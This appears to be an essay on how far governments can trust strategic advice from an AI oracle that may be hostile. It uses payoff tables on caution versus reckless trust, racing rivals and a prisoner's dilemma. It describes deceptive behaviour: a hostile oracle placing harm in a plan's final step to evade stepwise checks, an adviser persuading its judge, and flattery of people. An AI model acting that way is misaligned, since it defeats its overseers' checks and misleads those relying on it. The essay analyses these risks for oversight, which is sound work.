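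The principal can still judge the plan on its merits, as Alex judged moves instead of advisers in the first chess game. That worked because Alex understood chess well enough to see why a move was good. As Yudkowsky argues, the more an oracle's plan depends on things its readers don't know, the less their own judgement adds. Limiting the oracle to choosing among plans the generals have already drawn up avoids this problem, but it rules out plans they could not have invented.

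Breaking a plan into steps lets the principal test part of it. Christiano expects AI systems to carry out large technical projects by combining skills they learned on small tasks with quick feedback. A government could similarly carry out an embargo strategy in steps and stop if an early one goes badly. If stopping early limits the loss to 60, the threshold for α falls from 0.91 to 0.4. But a hostile oracle would put the harm in the last step, so splitting a plan helps when that step is small or reversible and does little when the whole plan leads up to an invasion.

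A principal who needs a single plan also cannot hedge across cases. The health service in Fudenberg and Liang's model can extend its trust one group of patients at a time, but a government with one war to end cannot divide its decision that way.

Distrust removes most of the value of a one-off plan unless α is very high. It removes much less of the value of proofs, tested designs and repeated forecasts, which a state could also use to gain power. How much of an oracle's total strategic value survives therefore depends on the contest. More survives in a long technology competition, which consists largely of designs that people can test, than in a week-long crisis, which consists mostly of choices that nobody can test.

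### A rival who trusts its own oracle

Bostrom warns that even an oracle that works exactly as intended would give its operator immense power, possibly a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. The operator might not use that power for the common good. A principal who discounts an oracle's advice may therefore lose to one who doesn't.

Suppose two rivals each have an AI like the triage doctor's and face many decisions of that kind. The cautious one uses the trust region for its α, and the reckless one believes every report. The reckless side gets 100% of the AI's value if its AI is aligned and −600% if it is hostile. The worst-case rule gives the cautious side these shares:

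| α | Cautious, AI aligned | Cautious, AI hostile | Cautious, on average | Reckless, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 63% | −107% | 20% | −75% |
| 0.90 | 89% | −239% | 56% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 96% | −323% | 75% | 65% |
| 0.99 | over 99% | −460% | 94% | 93% |

The cautious side comes out ahead of its reckless rival exactly when the rival's AI is hostile, which happens one time in ten if that AI has the same α of 0.9. The cautious side is then far ahead, even if its own AI is hostile too. If both AIs are aligned, the cautious side falls behind, but not by much once α reaches 0.9.

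Whether caution is the better choice depends on how the size of a lead affects the outcome. If the benefits grow in proportion to the lead, caution is better on average at every α in the table. If the side with even the smallest lead wins everything, the cautious side loses nine contests in ten at α = 0.9, whereas copying its rival would give it an even chance. Real contests lie between these extremes, with a trade rivalry closer to the first and a race to be first with a decisive weapon closer to the second.

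With a one-off plan, the same pressure can make both sides accept a bet that neither wants. The plan that gains 10 if the oracle is aligned and loses 90 if not has an average payoff of −10 in isolation when α is 0.8 for both sides' oracles. Suppose also that a side whose plan succeeds when the other's doesn't takes a further 50 from the other. Each cell of the table gives one side's average payoff.

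| | Rival refuses its oracle's plan | Rival follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −40 |
| Follow | +30 | −10 |

Each side does better by following its oracle, whatever the rival does, yet when both follow, both end up at −10 when they could have stayed at zero. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Following is the better choice here whenever the lead is worth more than 12.5. Below that figure, refusing is better whatever the rival does, but a reckless rival can still do harm. If the lead is worth 10 and the rival follows its oracle anyway, the rival loses 2 on average and the side that refuses loses 8.

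*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* raises the same problem for a case in which the advice is to slow down. It describes the hope that trustworthy AI advisers would warn against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and that people would coordinate around the warning. The essay notes that if some groups listen to cautious models while others race ahead, a situation in which everyone gains by holding back together becomes a prisoner's dilemma. One principal can't fix that by discounting the advice it receives. The two sides would need an agreement and a way to check each other's compliance.

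Caution delays the principal least when advice can be checked quickly. A side that verifies each proof before using it falls behind only by the time the check takes, which in the Navier–Stokes case was 17 hours after an initial 88. A side that spends a year testing a design while its rival builds it at once could lose the race, even though its rule was sound. The cautious side would also suffer if a hostile oracle talked a reckless rival into a war, since the war would harm both countries. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* models a similar adviser, an expert that mixes honest results with ones chosen to mislead the learner.

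### An aligned adviser that is persuasive and wrong

All these figures assume that an aligned oracle is right, or at least accurately estimates how likely it is to be wrong. Even at α = 1, an oracle could be on the principal's side, report exactly what it believes and still be mistaken, with arguments good enough to convince everyone.

The danger is greatest for advice that people can't check. A commenter on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* points out that current AI systems learn from far more data than people need. They can become superhuman at games, mathematics and coding, where feedback is plentiful, while lagging in philosophy and long-term strategy. A principal impressed by an oracle's proofs may also trust its strategic advice. Suppose the oracle is right 99% of the time about mathematics and 60% of the time about strategy, but sounds equally sure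 of both. If the principal assumes it is as accurate about strategy as about mathematics, a plan that gains 10 if right and loses 30 if wrong will seem to be worth 9.6 on average, when it is actually worth −6.

Training can make this worse. In fields with no clear way to score an answer, developers may have to rely on human ratings, and Yudkowsky notes that raters make systematic, predictable errors. An AI graded by professional philosophers would learn to convince philosophers, much as Kenton and colleagues' model learned to convince its judge. *Good AI Epistemics* adds that developers have a motive to train away any worries an AI expresses about AI development, and that an adviser eager to please may tell people what they want to hear instead of serving their long-term interests.

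A mistaken adviser is much less dangerous than a hostile one that errs equally often, because it doesn't seek out the most harmful mistakes. Its mistakes can still do serious harm if it searches very many plans and recommends the one it rates highest, since the top-rated plans tend to include those it has overrated most.

Honest mistakes also call for different defences than deception does. A mistaken adviser doesn't save its errors for the decision that matters, so its track record on the same kind of question is good evidence of its reliability. Hiding which questions are tests doesn't help. Asking a second copy of the oracle is little help, because it would make the same mistake, as would a rival's oracle trained on the same data. Two governments could go to war because each followed sincere but wrong advice about how to deter the other.

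Some questions can't be settled by observing what happens. An aligned oracle might persuade a government to write a mistaken moral principle into its constitution, such as giving no weight to the suffering of animals or future people. No later result would show that the principle was wrong, so the government would have to rely on keeping the decision open to revision and on citizens who had not all taken their ethics from the same adviser.
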